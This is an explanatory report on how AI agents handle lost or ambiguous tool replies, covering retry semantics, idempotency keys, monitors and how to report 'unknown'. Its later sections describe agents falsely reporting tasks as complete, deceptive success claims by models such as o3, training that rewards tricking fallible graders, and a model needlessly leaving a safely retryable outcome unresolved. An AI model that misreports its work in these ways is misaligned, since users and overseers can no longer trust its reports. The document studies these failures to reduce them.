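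- Grounding: code rejects the answer if none of its main values appears in any tool output.
- Restatement: if the answer contains no value to check, code asks the agent to state its result.
- Relevance: the second model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one the user asked.

An agent could revise a rejected answer and submit it once more. The researchers adopted these narrower checks after an early version, which only asked the model whether an answer was fabricated, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 times).

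Across all nine faults, the monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. With partial data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. A version with only the three code checks did no better than no monitor, at 40.7%.

The revenue answer passes all four checks because they compare it only with what the agent received or was asked. Adding up the retrieved rows again gives the same $32,000, the figure comes from real tool output, and the answer states it clearly and addresses the user's question. None of the checks compares what the agent received with what the database holds. The monitor was triggered by errors, and a shortened reply doesn't contain one, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault.

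The agent or the harness would need information from outside the fragment to catch the mistake, such as the number of rows in the full table. A query for that number might have worked even in this test, because it returns a single row, which the fault couldn't shorten. Asking the database to add up the revenue might have worked for the same reason.

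## Timeouts and ambiguous acknowledgments

After a timeout, as with the order to outpost C, an agent has no reply to examine, not even a partial one such as half of a table. It can't tell from the silence alone whether the action happened.

### What silence can mean

Suppose the harness waits 30 seconds for a reply about C and then gives up. At least three situations would look the same to the agent:

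- The request never arrived, so C has no order.
- The order reached C's inbox, but the network lost the reply.
- The request is still on its way, or the receiver is still working on it, so C has no order yet but will get one later.

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues use the term "timeout-after-dispatch" for both a lost reply and an action that is still running, such as Joshi's command that ran past its time limit.

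The receiver may also have crashed. In an interview with Dr. Dobb's, the database researcher Jim Gray explained that when both computers and links can fail, nobody can tell a failed computer from a failed line to it. If the line between two working computers breaks, each may treat the other as down and carry on alone. Both might then pay out $10, and their databases would no longer match.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) defines this kind of ambiguity as observation equivalence. Two hidden outcomes, s and s′, are observation-equivalent for a response o if P(o | s) = P(o | s′) and every query made before the action's effect becomes visible returns the same result in both cases. After a timeout, an action that never happened, one that happened and one still in progress are observation-equivalent. Even a better model can't tell them apart from the timeout alone. It needs more evidence,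 which a query may not provide while the action is still in progress.

Li tested nine models on six simulated services for tasks such as billing customers and publishing posts. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and all nine predate the best models of December 2026. The timeout message was the same whatever had happened. In one version of the fault, the request took effect 90 simulated seconds after the agent sent it. In another, the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

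Frontier models told to act exactly once usually checked the state before retrying. When only the reply was missing, they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, the check found nothing, and they duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

Across the whole study, agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate. Some of those reports may have been true by the end of the run, because Li counts a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it.

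Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, set out what a repeated request does in each situation. They assume that the agent has also looked for the result and found nothing, and that the receiver can't recognise the second request as a copy:

| What really happened | If the agent stops | If the agent sends again |
|---|---|---|
| The action failed before it began | It never happens | It happens once |
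| The action is still running | It happens once | It happens twice |
| The action finished but isn't visible yet | It happens once | It happens twice |

Resending the order is right in one of the three situations and wrong in the other two. Whether the second copy matters depends on the type of order. If C receives "be at the bridge by 18:00" twice, nothing changes, but if it receives "advance two kilometres" twice, it could advance four. Liu and colleagues weight the three situations equally for scoring, but some are more likely than others on a real network.

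### The chance that the action happened

A simple model shows how the odds depend on the network. Let q be the probability that the network loses the request, and r the probability that it loses the reply. Assume the losses are independent, and the receiver acts on every request it gets and finishes before the time limit.

The sender can then hear nothing in two ways. The network may lose the request, with probability q. Or the request may arrive, the receiver may act and the network may lose the reply, with probability (1 − q)r. The chance that the action happened, given no reply, is the second probability divided by the total:

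P(action happened | no reply) = (1 − q)r / (q + (1 − q)r)

Suppose q and r are both 0.1. Out of 100 requests, the network loses ten and the receiver acts on the other 90. The network then loses nine of the 90 replies. The sender gets no reply to 19 requests, and the receiver acted on nine of them (47%). An agent that reported "done" whenever it got no reply would be wrong in 53% of those cases, and one that reported "failed" would be wrong in 47%.

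| Requests lost (q) | Replies lost (r) | Silences per 100 requests | Action happened, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19 | 47% |
| 10% | 40% | 46 | 78% |
| 40% | 10% | 46 | 13% |

The last two rows have the same number of missing replies, so a sender who only counts those can't distinguish the two cases, even though a missing reply usually means success in one and failure in the other. To find out which case applies, someone would have to compare the sender's records with the receiver's.

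Request losses and reply losses may not be independent. If a request has just got through, the link was working a moment ago, so the reply may have a better chance than usual. The formula still works if r is the share of replies lost among requests that arrived. With q at 0.1 and r at only 0.02, the chance that the action happened falls from 47% to 15%. This chance also falls if the receiver sometimes crashes or silently ignores a request.

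Slow actions complicate the calculation further. Suppose q and r are both 0.1, and one in ten of the requests that arrive is still running at the time limit. Out of 1,000 requests, the network loses 100. Another 90 are still running, and 81 have finished but their replies went missing. That makes 271 silences:

| Situation | Share of silences |
|---|---|
| The request never arrived | 37% |
| The action is still running | 33% |
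| The action finished, but the reply went missing | 30% |

At the time limit, the action has happened in only 30% of the silent cases. If the actions still running all finish, the figure rises to 63%. An agent that correctly says "C does not have the order" at 17:01 may therefore be wrong by 17:05. Waiting longer before giving up would leave fewer actions still running, but it would also delay the report to the officer.

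### Three attempts without a reply

Now suppose the agent sends the order three times, hears nothing after any of them, and the receiver has no way to recognise a repeat. With q and r both at 0.1 and every action finishing in time, each silent attempt has a 9/19 chance of having taken effect. If the attempts are independent, the results are:

- no attempt took effect: (10/19)³, or 15%
- exactly one took effect: 3 × (9/19) × (10/19)², or 39%
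- two or three took effect: the remaining 46%.

The probability that at least one attempt took effect is therefore 85%. If the agent reported "I tried three times and could not deliver the order", it would usually be wrong about the delivery, even though the report sounds like an honest admission of failure. "C has the order" would usually be true, but the agent would have no evidence for it, and the officer would not learn from it that C might have received the order two or three times.

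These figures depend heavily on the attempts being independent. At those loss rates, three attempts in a row should go unanswered only about seven times in 1,000 (0.19³). A sender who sees this happen should suspect that something else is wrong, such as a broken link.

At the other extreme, a single fault might affect all three attempts in the same way. The chance that the action happened at all would then be 47%, the same as for one attempt, and if it happened, it would have happened three times. The chance of success would be well below 85%, so the extra attempts would add less assurance, but the chance of a duplicate would barely change.

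### The Two Generals' Problem

Sending acknowledgments of acknowledgments can't guarantee coordination, and a thought experiment called the Two Generals' Problem shows why. Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the problem and an impossibility proof in 1975, with two groups of gangsters instead of generals. Gray introduced the military version in *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978).

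*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army camped on hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between them. The divisions will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start without a plan, and neither will attack unless sure the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour for the trip and may get lost or captured.

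General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that B received it, so A won't attack. B sends an acknowledgment, which also arrives. A now knows that B has the plan, but B doesn't know whether the acknowledgment got through. Without it, A would not attack, so B can't safely attack either. A could acknowledge the acknowledgment, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived, so the problem remains even if every message gets through.

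To prove that no exchange of messages can work, Halpern and Moses use induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack:

1. If no message arrives, B doesn't know about the plan, so the generals can't be sure of attacking together.
2. Assume that k delivered messages are not enough, and suppose for the sake of argument that k + 1 are.
3. Whoever sends the last of those messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
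4. The method is supposed to guarantee that if one general attacks, both do. The intended receiver must therefore attack even if the last message goes missing.
5. The last message then makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough. This contradicts step 2.

Since zero messages aren't enough, one isn't enough either, nor are two, and so on for any finite number. The proof holds however rarely messengers go missing, as long as any of them might.

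### What the proof leaves possible

A sender can still sometimes know whether a remote action happened. In the story, A learns that B received the plan as soon as B's acknowledgment arrives. The headquarters is in the same position with C. If C confirms the order only after it is in the inbox, the headquarters needs to receive just one reply to answer the officer's question. The agent can then truthfully report that C has the order, even if C doesn't know that the reply got through.

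The headquarters can't guarantee that both sides will agree about what each knows. C can't tell whether its reply arrived. If the reply was lost, the officer may think C never got the order while C is already preparing to move. This matters most if the outposts should move only when all of them are certain the others will too. The headquarters then faces the generals' problem, with three outposts instead of two divisions.

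Coordination can also be very likely to succeed despite the proof. Suppose General A sends three messengers by separate routes, each with a 10% chance of not arriving, and attacks whatever happens. If B attacks on receiving any of the messages, A will attack alone only once in 1,000 times. The problem rules out this arrangement because it requires certainty, but a real commander might accept the risk.

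If any message can be lost, any reply can be too, so the sender may never learn whether C has the order. Retrying makes a reply more likely, but no fixed number of attempts guarantees one.

### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the generals' difficulty in terms of what each side knows about the other's knowledge. They write Eφ when everyone in a group knows a fact φ, and E²φ when everyone knows that everyone knows it. The fact is common knowledge, written Cφ, if this continues without end:

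Cφ ≡ Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

When a father tells a group of children something while they are together, it becomes common knowledge at once, because each child sees the others hear it. If he instead tells each child privately, they will all know it, but none will know that the others do.

Messages between distant parties are more like the private conversations, because each one that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge. When C receives the order, C knows about it. C's reply lets the headquarters know that C knows, and a further acknowledgment would let C know that the headquarters knows this. Each further level would need another message, so no finite number of messages can complete the series.

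*A computer scientist looks at game theory* gives two results that together rule out a guaranteed coordinated attack. The first is that if there is no limit on how long a message may take, its delivery can never become common knowledge. The second is that in any system that guarantees a coordinated attack, the attack must be common knowledge when it happens. *Common knowledge revisited* gives a broader form of the first result, showing that where communication isn't guaranteed, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so without any communication.

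Many practical tasks don't require full common knowledge. Halpern and Moses also define weaker forms, which are enough for actions that must happen eventually or within a certain time of each other. Many systems that can't achieve full common knowledge can achieve these. The outposts have until 18:00 to move, so they don't need to act at the same instant. If the network could guarantee delivery within ten minutes, an order sent at 17:00 would reach all three in time, but a network that may lose every copy can't guarantee that.

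### When the reply only means "accepted"

A reply can settle whether an action happened only if it is about the action itself. Many services reply before they have done the work. They queue the request and return "accepted", which has a standard HTTP status code, 202. This reply shows that the first server has the request, but not whether the action has happened or ever will.

Suppose the gateway loses 10% of the orders it accepts, without sending any further notice. An "accepted" reply to the order for C would then mean a 90% chance that C gets the order. That is much better than the 47% after a silence, but an agent that reported "C has the order" after every such reply would still be wrong one time in ten.

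*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses an early example from the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. The network returned an acknowledgment called "Request For Next Message" whenever it delivered a message to a computer. This helped the network control congestion but was of little use to the programs that sent the messages. Those programs needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message, and that computer could still fail after the message arrived. Only the receiving program could tell them, by replying "I did it" or "I didn't", as the paper puts it.

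This is an example of Saltzer and colleagues' end-to-end argument. Some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. The network alone can't provide these functions, though a partial version in the network may improve performance.

Their main example is copying a file from computer A to computer B. A program on A reads the file from disk and passes it to the network, and a program on B receives it and writes it to its own disk. The network might lose or damage some of the data, but a disk could also be faulty, a program could make a copying mistake, or either computer could crash halfway through. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only the first of these failures.

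The remedy is to store a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents, with the original. After the transfer, the program on B reads the new copy back from its disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to A. The program on A declares the transfer complete only if the two values match. This check covers every step because it tests the finished copy.

The paper also describes what happened at M.I.T. when programmers relied on the network instead. Gateways connected several local networks, and a checksum protected each packet between gateways but not while it was in a gateway's memory. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two neighbouring bytes about once in every million bytes. The fault damaged many of an operating system's source files, even though every acknowledgment could have been accurate about its own hop. The files' owners had to find and correct the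 errors by comparing the files with old printed listings.

Acknowledgments inside the network can still save a lot of work, although the final check is still necessary. If a network loses one packet in 100 and doesn't resend it, a file of 100 packets has a 37% chance of arriving whole, and a file of 500 packets has less than a 1% chance. Resending only the lost packets takes far less work than resending the whole file each time.

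The receiving computer could instead accept responsibility for the action when it accepts the message, so that "accepted" is a promise that the action will follow. Saltzer and colleagues note that this isn't enough if the action should go ahead only when similar actions elsewhere succeed, or if the application may refuse or fail. A gateway that accepts an order for B and later finds that the address is outdated would need a way to send a second reply. If the agent has already reported "all three notified" and stopped, that reply may go unread.

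A confirmation from C's own mail server that the order is in the inbox would be enough for the staff officer's request, but it would not show that C had moved.

### At most once, at least once, exactly once

A network may deliver a message twice because of its own retries, and good network software can remove the extra copy. But Saltzer and colleagues point out that if an application resends a request after a timeout, the network handles it as a new message, so only the application can detect the duplicate. Their example is a remote user who gets no response from a computer and starts a second login.

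Engineers describe what a system promises about repeated requests in three ways:

- At-most-once execution means that the action happens once or not at all. A sender can achieve this by sending the request a single time, provided that the network doesn't duplicate it.
- At-least-once execution means that the action happens one or more times. A sender can achieve this by repeating the request until a reply arrives.
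- Exactly-once execution means that the action happens once, with no omission and no duplicate.

With q and r both at 0.1 and the same assumptions as before, the three compare as follows:

| Method | Never happens | Happens once | Happens more than once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a single time | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Repeat until a reply arrives | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Repeat until a reply arrives, and the receiver ignores copies | 0% | 100% | 0% |

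Repeating the request replaces omissions with duplicates, but doesn't raise the share of cases in which the action happens exactly once. The 10% in the second row comes from cases where the reply to the first copy that took effect was lost, so the sender kept resending until another copy took effect. Which mistake is worse depends on the task. A missing order to retreat could be far more serious than a repeated one, but most people would rather a shop forgot to charge them than charged them twice.

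Li proves that combining the two weaker guarantees gives exactly-once execution. The sender must repeat a request, with the same idempotency key, until a reply arrives, so that the request is not lost. The receiver, which can recognise copies by their key, must carry out the request at most once and return the original result for any copy.

If the receiver has no such rule, even a normal success reply can leave unclear how many times the action happened. In one of Li's fault scenarios, the network delivered a request twice, the service carried out both copies, and the agent received an ordinary success reply. Frontier models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these runs, although they hadn't retried anything and nothing in the reply indicated a second copy.

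The guarantee also depends on the sender retrying until it gets a reply. It is consistent with the Two Generals' Problem because it assumes that some request and its reply will eventually get through. An agent that gives up after three unanswered attempts no longer has that guarantee. If the receiver ignores copies, the agent can be sure that the order didn't take effect more than once, but it still can't tell whether C has it.

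## Retrying, checking and reporting an unknown outcome

An agent that gets no reply still has to decide what to do next and what to tell its user. It has four main choices:

| Choice | When it works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The action never happened, or the receiver ignores copies | A duplicate |
| Check the state, then decide | The effect is already visible | Acting on an out-of-date answer |
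| Wait, then check | Delays have a short, known limit | Missing a deadline |
| Report that the outcome is unknown | Someone can find out or decide in time | The task stays unfinished until they do |

### Idempotency keys

An action is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's status to "active" is idempotent, but charging the customer isn't. An idempotency key makes an action such as a charge safe to repeat. Leach's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes how the payments company Stripe uses these keys. The client creates a unique identifier for each operation and sends it with every attempt, so the server can recognise repeats. If an earlier attempt stopped partway, the server resumes the work, or starts again if it had undone that attempt. If the operation finished but the reply was lost, the server returns the saved result.

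An idempotency key protects a retry only if the receiving service supports it, and the protection can expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, Stripe may remove keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and it then treats a reused key as a new request. Many services don't accept keys, and the proposed web standard for them, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, was still a draft in October 2026.

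Agents use keys when they are available. Li compared ordinary services, most of which took no keys, with modified versions that accepted a key for every action that wasn't already safe to repeat. With the modified versions, agents attached keys in 98% of runs with a fault, and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When a request was still in progress, agents resent it with the original key 432 times without causing a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the original request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

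An idempotency key prevents duplicates, but it doesn't show the sender what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) replayed recorded tool requests from two models and crashed the sending program just after each action took effect. The receiver recognised repeated keys, so there were no duplicates. But when Xu switched off the step that looks up the outcome at the receiver, all 100 outcomes remained ambiguous. An agent could then retry safely, but couldn't yet truthfully report success or failure.

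### Postconditions and three-valued checks

To look up an outcome, the agent or harness needs a postcondition. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues write it as a function C(S′), which is 1 if S′, the state after the action, shows every expected effect fully and correctly, and 0 otherwise. Someone has to write this function for each kind of action, because software can't work out what the user wanted from the request alone.

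C(S′) is either true or false, but the program that evaluates it may be unable to read S′. The researchers therefore define a verifier that returns true, false or unknown. If the postcondition is "the order is in C's inbox" and the link to C is down, the verifier returns unknown.

When changes take time to become visible, a check can still show the old state after an action has taken effect, so "false" is the hardest result to trust. Li looked at runs in which only the reply was missing and the agent checked before resending. Agents caused duplicates in 0.8% of these runs when the service always showed its current state, and in 13.4% when its records could lag.

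A verifier should therefore return "false" only if the action hasn't happened and the original request can no longer take effect. Liu and colleagues build this condition into a rule for when a retry is justified:

retry justified ⇔ protected ∨ ∀w ∈ W: (ended(w) ∧ no effect(w))

A retry is justified if a valid idempotency key protects it, or if the original attempt has ended without any effect in every situation consistent with the reply and the service's documented guarantees. An empty search result usually doesn't meet the second condition, because the original request may still be running.

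Li proves that more checking doesn't solve the problem without a key or a time limit. Suppose that a request will never take effect in one case, and will take effect after a very long delay in another. Until the delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always finishes the task in the first case must eventually resend the request, so it will also resend it in the second case and cause a duplicate.

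Waiting before checking helps if the service has a known limit on delays. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got the action done exactly once in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour achieved this in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys that the harness attached automatically, the success rate was 94% and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

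### The verify-before-retry experiment

Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined checks and keys in a wrapper around the agent's tools. After an ambiguous reply, the wrapper checks the postcondition and resends the request only if the check shows that the action didn't happen. They tested it in a simulator with four kinds of failure, at three levels of severity:

| Failure mode | What happens | Low | Medium | High |
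|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after dispatch | The server starts or finishes the action, but the agent gets no reply in time | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| Delayed visibility | The action works, but a check shows the old state | 5% | 15% | 25% |
| Partial success | Only some parts of the action take effect | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| Stale conflict | Another program has changed the state, so the action fails | 2% | 5% | 10% |

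In the customer task, the agent had to create a customer record, set the status to ACTIVE and send exactly one welcome message. In the invoice task, it had to update an invoice row, create a matching record and mark that record RECORDED. The researchers ran each of the two tasks 25 times at each level, with and without the wrapper, for 300 runs in total. Every run used Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

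| Task and fault level | Success, without → with wrapper | Runs with duplicates, without → with wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% → 100% | 20% → 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% → 100% | 44% → 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% → 100% | 72% → 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% → 100% | 32% → 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% → 96% | 52% → 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% → 100% | 76% → 20% |

The wrapper reduced duplicates in all six comparisons. The paper's summary calls the reduction significant in every setting, but the p-values are below 0.05 in only four. The other two are for the customer task, at the low level (p = 0.050) and the medium level (p = 0.062). Success rose significantly only in the customer task at the high level.

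The comparison also favoured the wrapper, because the prompt told agents without it to retry without checking and not to use keys. Li tested a similar wrapper on four newer models that were free to check and were told to do everything exactly once. It made almost no difference to three of them. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, got 77% of runs exactly right with or without it. The weakest, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, improved from 59% to 62%.

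In a separate run of the customer task at the medium level, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tried to find out which part of the wrapper helped:

| Version | Success | Runs with duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Retry without checking | 58% | 42% |
| Check, never retry | 80% | 20% |
| Check, then retry if needed | 72% | 28% |

The improvement came from checking, and retrying added no measurable benefit. The version that never retried may have done better because each extra attempt could run into new faults.

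Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues say they used five metrics but define only success and duplicates, and they report no running times, tool calls or tokens. In Li's test, the similar wrapper barely increased token use, from 15,500 to 15,700 per run. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues also didn't measure whether the agents' final reports were true, so their results show that the wrapper prevents duplicates but not that it prevents false success reports.

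### Stepping through the algorithm

The paper prints the wrapper's algorithm, which takes an action, a verifier, a key and a maximum number of retries, N:

1. Send the action with its key.
2. Read the reply. If it indicates success, return "success". If it indicates a definite failure, return "failure".
3. If the reply is ambiguous, wait briefly and run the verifier.
4. If the verifier returns true, return "success". If it returns false, send the action again with the same key. If it returns unknown, do nothing.
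5. Go back to step 2, unless the loop has already run N times. In that case, return "failure".

The experiment used N = 1. Suppose the network loses the original request. The wrapper times out, finds no effect and sends the action again. The loop has now run once, so it ends, and the wrapper returns "failure" without reading the new reply, even if the retry worked. With a larger N, the same problem occurs on the last retry.

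The algorithm also returns "failure" if the outcome is still unknown when the loop ends, because it can return only two results, while the verifier can return three. Checking once more after the loop and letting the algorithm return "unknown" would fix both faults.

These faults are in the printed description, and the researchers' code may differ. The results couldn't show whether the code has them, because the success rate depends on the final state of the simulated world, not on what the wrapper returned. A customer record can be correct even if the wrapper returned an error saying that the update had failed.

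The algorithm also skips the verifier when a reply indicates success. It would therefore miss a partial success returned with a success status, which is one of the four failures it is meant to handle. This is another fault in the description, and it conflicts with the paper's principle that the wrapper should check effects independently of the reply.

According to the paper, the wrapper resolved ambiguous states internally and did not pass them on to the model. Every run with the wrapper was set up this way, so the results can't show what the model would have reported if it had known that an outcome was uncertain.

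The wrapper calculates its key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a "timestamp bucket", a period whose length the paper doesn't give. The algorithm reuses the same key for its own retries, so those are safe. But if the agent receives "failure" and calls the tool again later, the key may change. With ten-minute buckets, calls at 17:09 and 17:11 would have different keys, and the receiver would carry out both. Two identical payments that the user intended could also fall in the same bucket, and the receiver would ignore one of them. A unique identifier for each intended operation, as Leach describes, avoids both problems.

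The paper doesn't show whether this happened in the 300 runs. But up to 20% of runs with the wrapper still had duplicates, and a key that the receiver recognises should prevent every duplicate caused by a retry. Either some simulated tools ignored the keys, or some repeated calls carried new ones.

The printed postcondition for the customer task requires only an activation time and a status of "activate" (the task itself calls for ACTIVE). It omits the welcome message, so it would hold whether the agent sent no messages or three. The invoice postcondition omits the matching record and its RECORDED status. The researchers may have used fuller checks in their code, since they describe a separate verifier for each action.

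However, this problem also seems to affect the results. At the high fault level, all 25 customer runs with the wrapper counted as successes, but five had duplicates. If the repeated action was the welcome message, those five runs failed the task as the paper describes it. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't show that every customer received exactly one message.

### Reporting "unknown"

If the same wrapper had handled the orders to the three outposts, it would have returned "success" for A, "success" for B because it doesn't check success replies, and "failure" for C because it couldn't reach C's inbox. An agent that repeated these results would tell the officer that A and B had the order and C didn't, which would be false about B and unsupported about C.

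The agent needs a way to say that it doesn't know. *When AI Agents Commit* includes such a status in a protocol for database changes: the 2026 paper puts a client that has lost the reply in a state called "OUTCOME UNKNOWN" until it retries or looks up the request by its identifier. The same status could go into an agent's final report. With only the gateway's replies, the agent could truthfully write:

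> The gateway returned success for A and B, but I have not confirmed that the order reached them. I got no reply about C. C may have the order, may not have it, or may receive it late. Could you radio C now, and confirm with A and B before relying on them to move?

This report is true even though the gateway's reply about B was wrong, because it describes the evidence instead of claiming that B has the order. It also gives the officer a reason to contact B.

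The agent could say more if it could check the inboxes and the gateway's delivery log:

| Outpost | Result of the check | Postcondition | What the agent can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The order is in the inbox | True | A has the order |
| B | The log shows a final rejection | False | B does not have the order, because its address is out of date |
| C | No connection | Unknown | I cannot tell whether C has the order |

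A useful report also helps the reader act. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that, when handing over an unfinished task, an agent list the requests it made, their known effects, the possibilities that remain, the work still to do, its permitted next steps and the resources used. For C, the most important details are the time of the order, the number of attempts and whether another copy would do any harm.

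Asking an operator can work better than relying on a check that may be out of date. In Li's tests, frontier models caused duplicates in 28–31% of runs with a hidden success when they could check the service's records, but in only 13% when they couldn't. Without a check, they usually asked a simulated operator, who always knew the answer. Real operators won't always know, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

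Giving agents a place to report uncertainty isn't enough. Li's agents could list uncertain actions when they finished, but in 80% of the runs with duplicates they reported the task as complete and listed none. An "unknown" status probably needs clear instructions about when to use it, like the OK or FAILED line that reduced fabrication after failed lookups. A harness could also set the status itself whenever a call times out and no later check establishes whether it succeeded.

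### Would agents say "unknown" too often?

An agent that reported "unknown" after every delay would be truthful but not very useful, because its user would have to finish most of the work. Some models give up unnecessarily. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key that made a retry safe, and it used the key in all 40 trials. When they also showed it an unrelated key, labelled as not recommended, the model left the outcome unresolved in 18 of 40 trials, although it could still have retried safely. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, made the safe retry every time.

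The agent should therefore report "unknown" only when it has no safe retry and no check that settles the question, and when a report costs less than a guess. Let p be the chance that the original action has happened or still will, which depends on how often the network loses requests and replies. Let D be the cost of a duplicate, O the cost of an omission, and U the cost of reporting "unknown", including the delay and the time someone spends finding out. On average:

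- retrying costs p × D
- treating the action as done costs (1 − p) × O
- reporting "unknown" costs U.

This assumes that the retry works and that the person who receives the report finds out what happened. Reporting is the cheapest choice when p is more than U/D and less than 1 − U/O. For example, if D is 10, O is 20 and U is 2:

| Chance that the action happened | Retry | Treat as done | Report "unknown" |
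|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.3 | 17.4 | 2 |
| 47% | 4.7 | 10.6 | 2 |
| 78% | 7.8 | 4.4 | 2 |

The agent should retry in the first row and report in the other two. If reporting cost 7 instead of 2, it would never be the lowest-cost choice for any p. A valid key reduces D almost to zero, so an agent that has one should retry.

The agent should therefore resend "move before 18:00" without asking the officer, but ask before resending "advance two kilometres". Delay also does more harm as 18:00 approaches. If the agent reports the problem at 17:01, the officer has almost an hour to radio C, but a report at 17:58 may come too late to help.

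The agent should use these consequences to decide what to do next, but they don't change what it may claim. If it resends the order and C confirms receipt, the accurate report is "C has the order, and may have received it twice", unless C can recognise copies.

Sharma (2026), in *FinalityBench*, puts a price on both kinds of mistake. In this simulation, a shop has to decide whether to send goods while a payment is still pending. Even the most reliable query returns "unknown" until the payment has settled or failed. Sharma built pairs of cases that looked identical at the time of the decision but had different outcomes, and compared two simple programs, measuring how much more each lost than a program that knew the outcome in advance:

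| Program | Loss if the payment settles | Loss if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships at the first sign of payment | $113 | $394 | $254 |
| Waits for a definite outcome | $199 | $8 | $104 |

Waiting cost much less overall, but it cost more when the payment went through, sometimes because the delivery deadline had passed. Sharma assumed the prices, but the program that waited still beat every program without that safeguard in all 45 variations Sharma tried.

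Recommending the next step to a model can also reduce unnecessary hand-offs. Zhu, Chen and colleagues gave two small open models the same evidence about interrupted tasks and blocked any unsafe action. The models completed 9 of 58 tasks safely and with proof when they had only the evidence, and 30 when a planning program also recommended the next step.

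## Whether false success reports are mistakes or deception

An agent that reports "C has the order" after a timeout may have overlooked the timeout, or it may have noticed it and claimed success anyway. The officer's message and the tool calls look the same in both cases, so they don't show whether the agent had registered the timeout when it wrote the report.

### Mistaken, careless and deceptive reports

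A model has registered a fact if the fact affected its reasoning or its next action. It isn't enough for the text to have been somewhere in its input. False reports then fall into three kinds:

- A mistaken report follows from what the model had registered. The agent said B had the order because the gateway had returned a success status.
- A careless report goes beyond what the model had registered. Nothing had settled the question, and the model claimed success without checking.
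- A deceptive report contradicts what the model had registered. The model had taken in that the action failed, or that the outcome was unknown, and told the user otherwise.

The agent's claim about C was careless if the agent overlooked C's timeout, but deceptive if its reasoning noted that C's status was unknown and it still wrote "notified".

This kind of deception can happen without a long-term plan and can be much milder than scheming, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

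Developers sometimes use "deception" more broadly. In GPT-5's system card, an August 2025 document describing the model's tests and risks, OpenAI applies the word to any answer that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This would include a model carelessly saying it ran a test when it didn't.

### Three explanations

One explanation is that the tool or the harness hid the failure from the model. This explanation assumes that the model would have reported the failure if it had been visible in the model's context.

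Another possible explanation is that the model detected the problem, but its instructions required an answer and gave it no way to report failure. The large effect of adding an OK or FAILED line to the prompt supports this explanation.

The remaining explanation is that training can reward false claims of success. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a grader gives one point for any answer it accepts and nothing otherwise, and accepts 30% of false claims of success. On a task the model can't do, claiming success scores 0.3 points on average and admitting failure scores zero, so training favours the false claim. Giving half a point for admitting failure would reverse this.

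OpenAI similarly writes in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their reasoning shows uncertainty, because success earns a high reward.

Such training could leave a model with a habit of ending its work with "done", which would produce careless reports. Or it could teach the model to work out what a grader will accept, which would produce deceptive ones. The explanations lead to different predictions:

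| Condition | Model lacked information | No way to report failure | Training rewarded finished-looking answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool declares the failure | False reports mostly stop | They continue until the model has another permitted answer | They continue if claiming success still seems to pay, or out of habit |
| The reasoning is visible | It treats the action as done | It notes the problem, then the need to answer | It notes the problem and how the answer will look, or shows only a habit |
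| The model expects a check | No change, unless it checks again itself | Little change | A habit continues; a strategy changes |

More than one explanation can apply to the same report. If a model learned in training to sound as if it had finished its task, a vague tool reply may be enough to make it report success.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-5

The GPT-5 card is a useful early case because OpenAI had changed what it rewarded in training. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. OpenAI therefore gave GPT-5's reasoning version tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, and rewarded it for admitting it couldn't do them. Some were coding tasks without the network access or hardware they needed. In others, OpenAI disabled a browsing tool, made it return error codes, or removed an image the user asked about.

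OpenAI then measured how often each model's answers were deceptive under its broad definition:

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |

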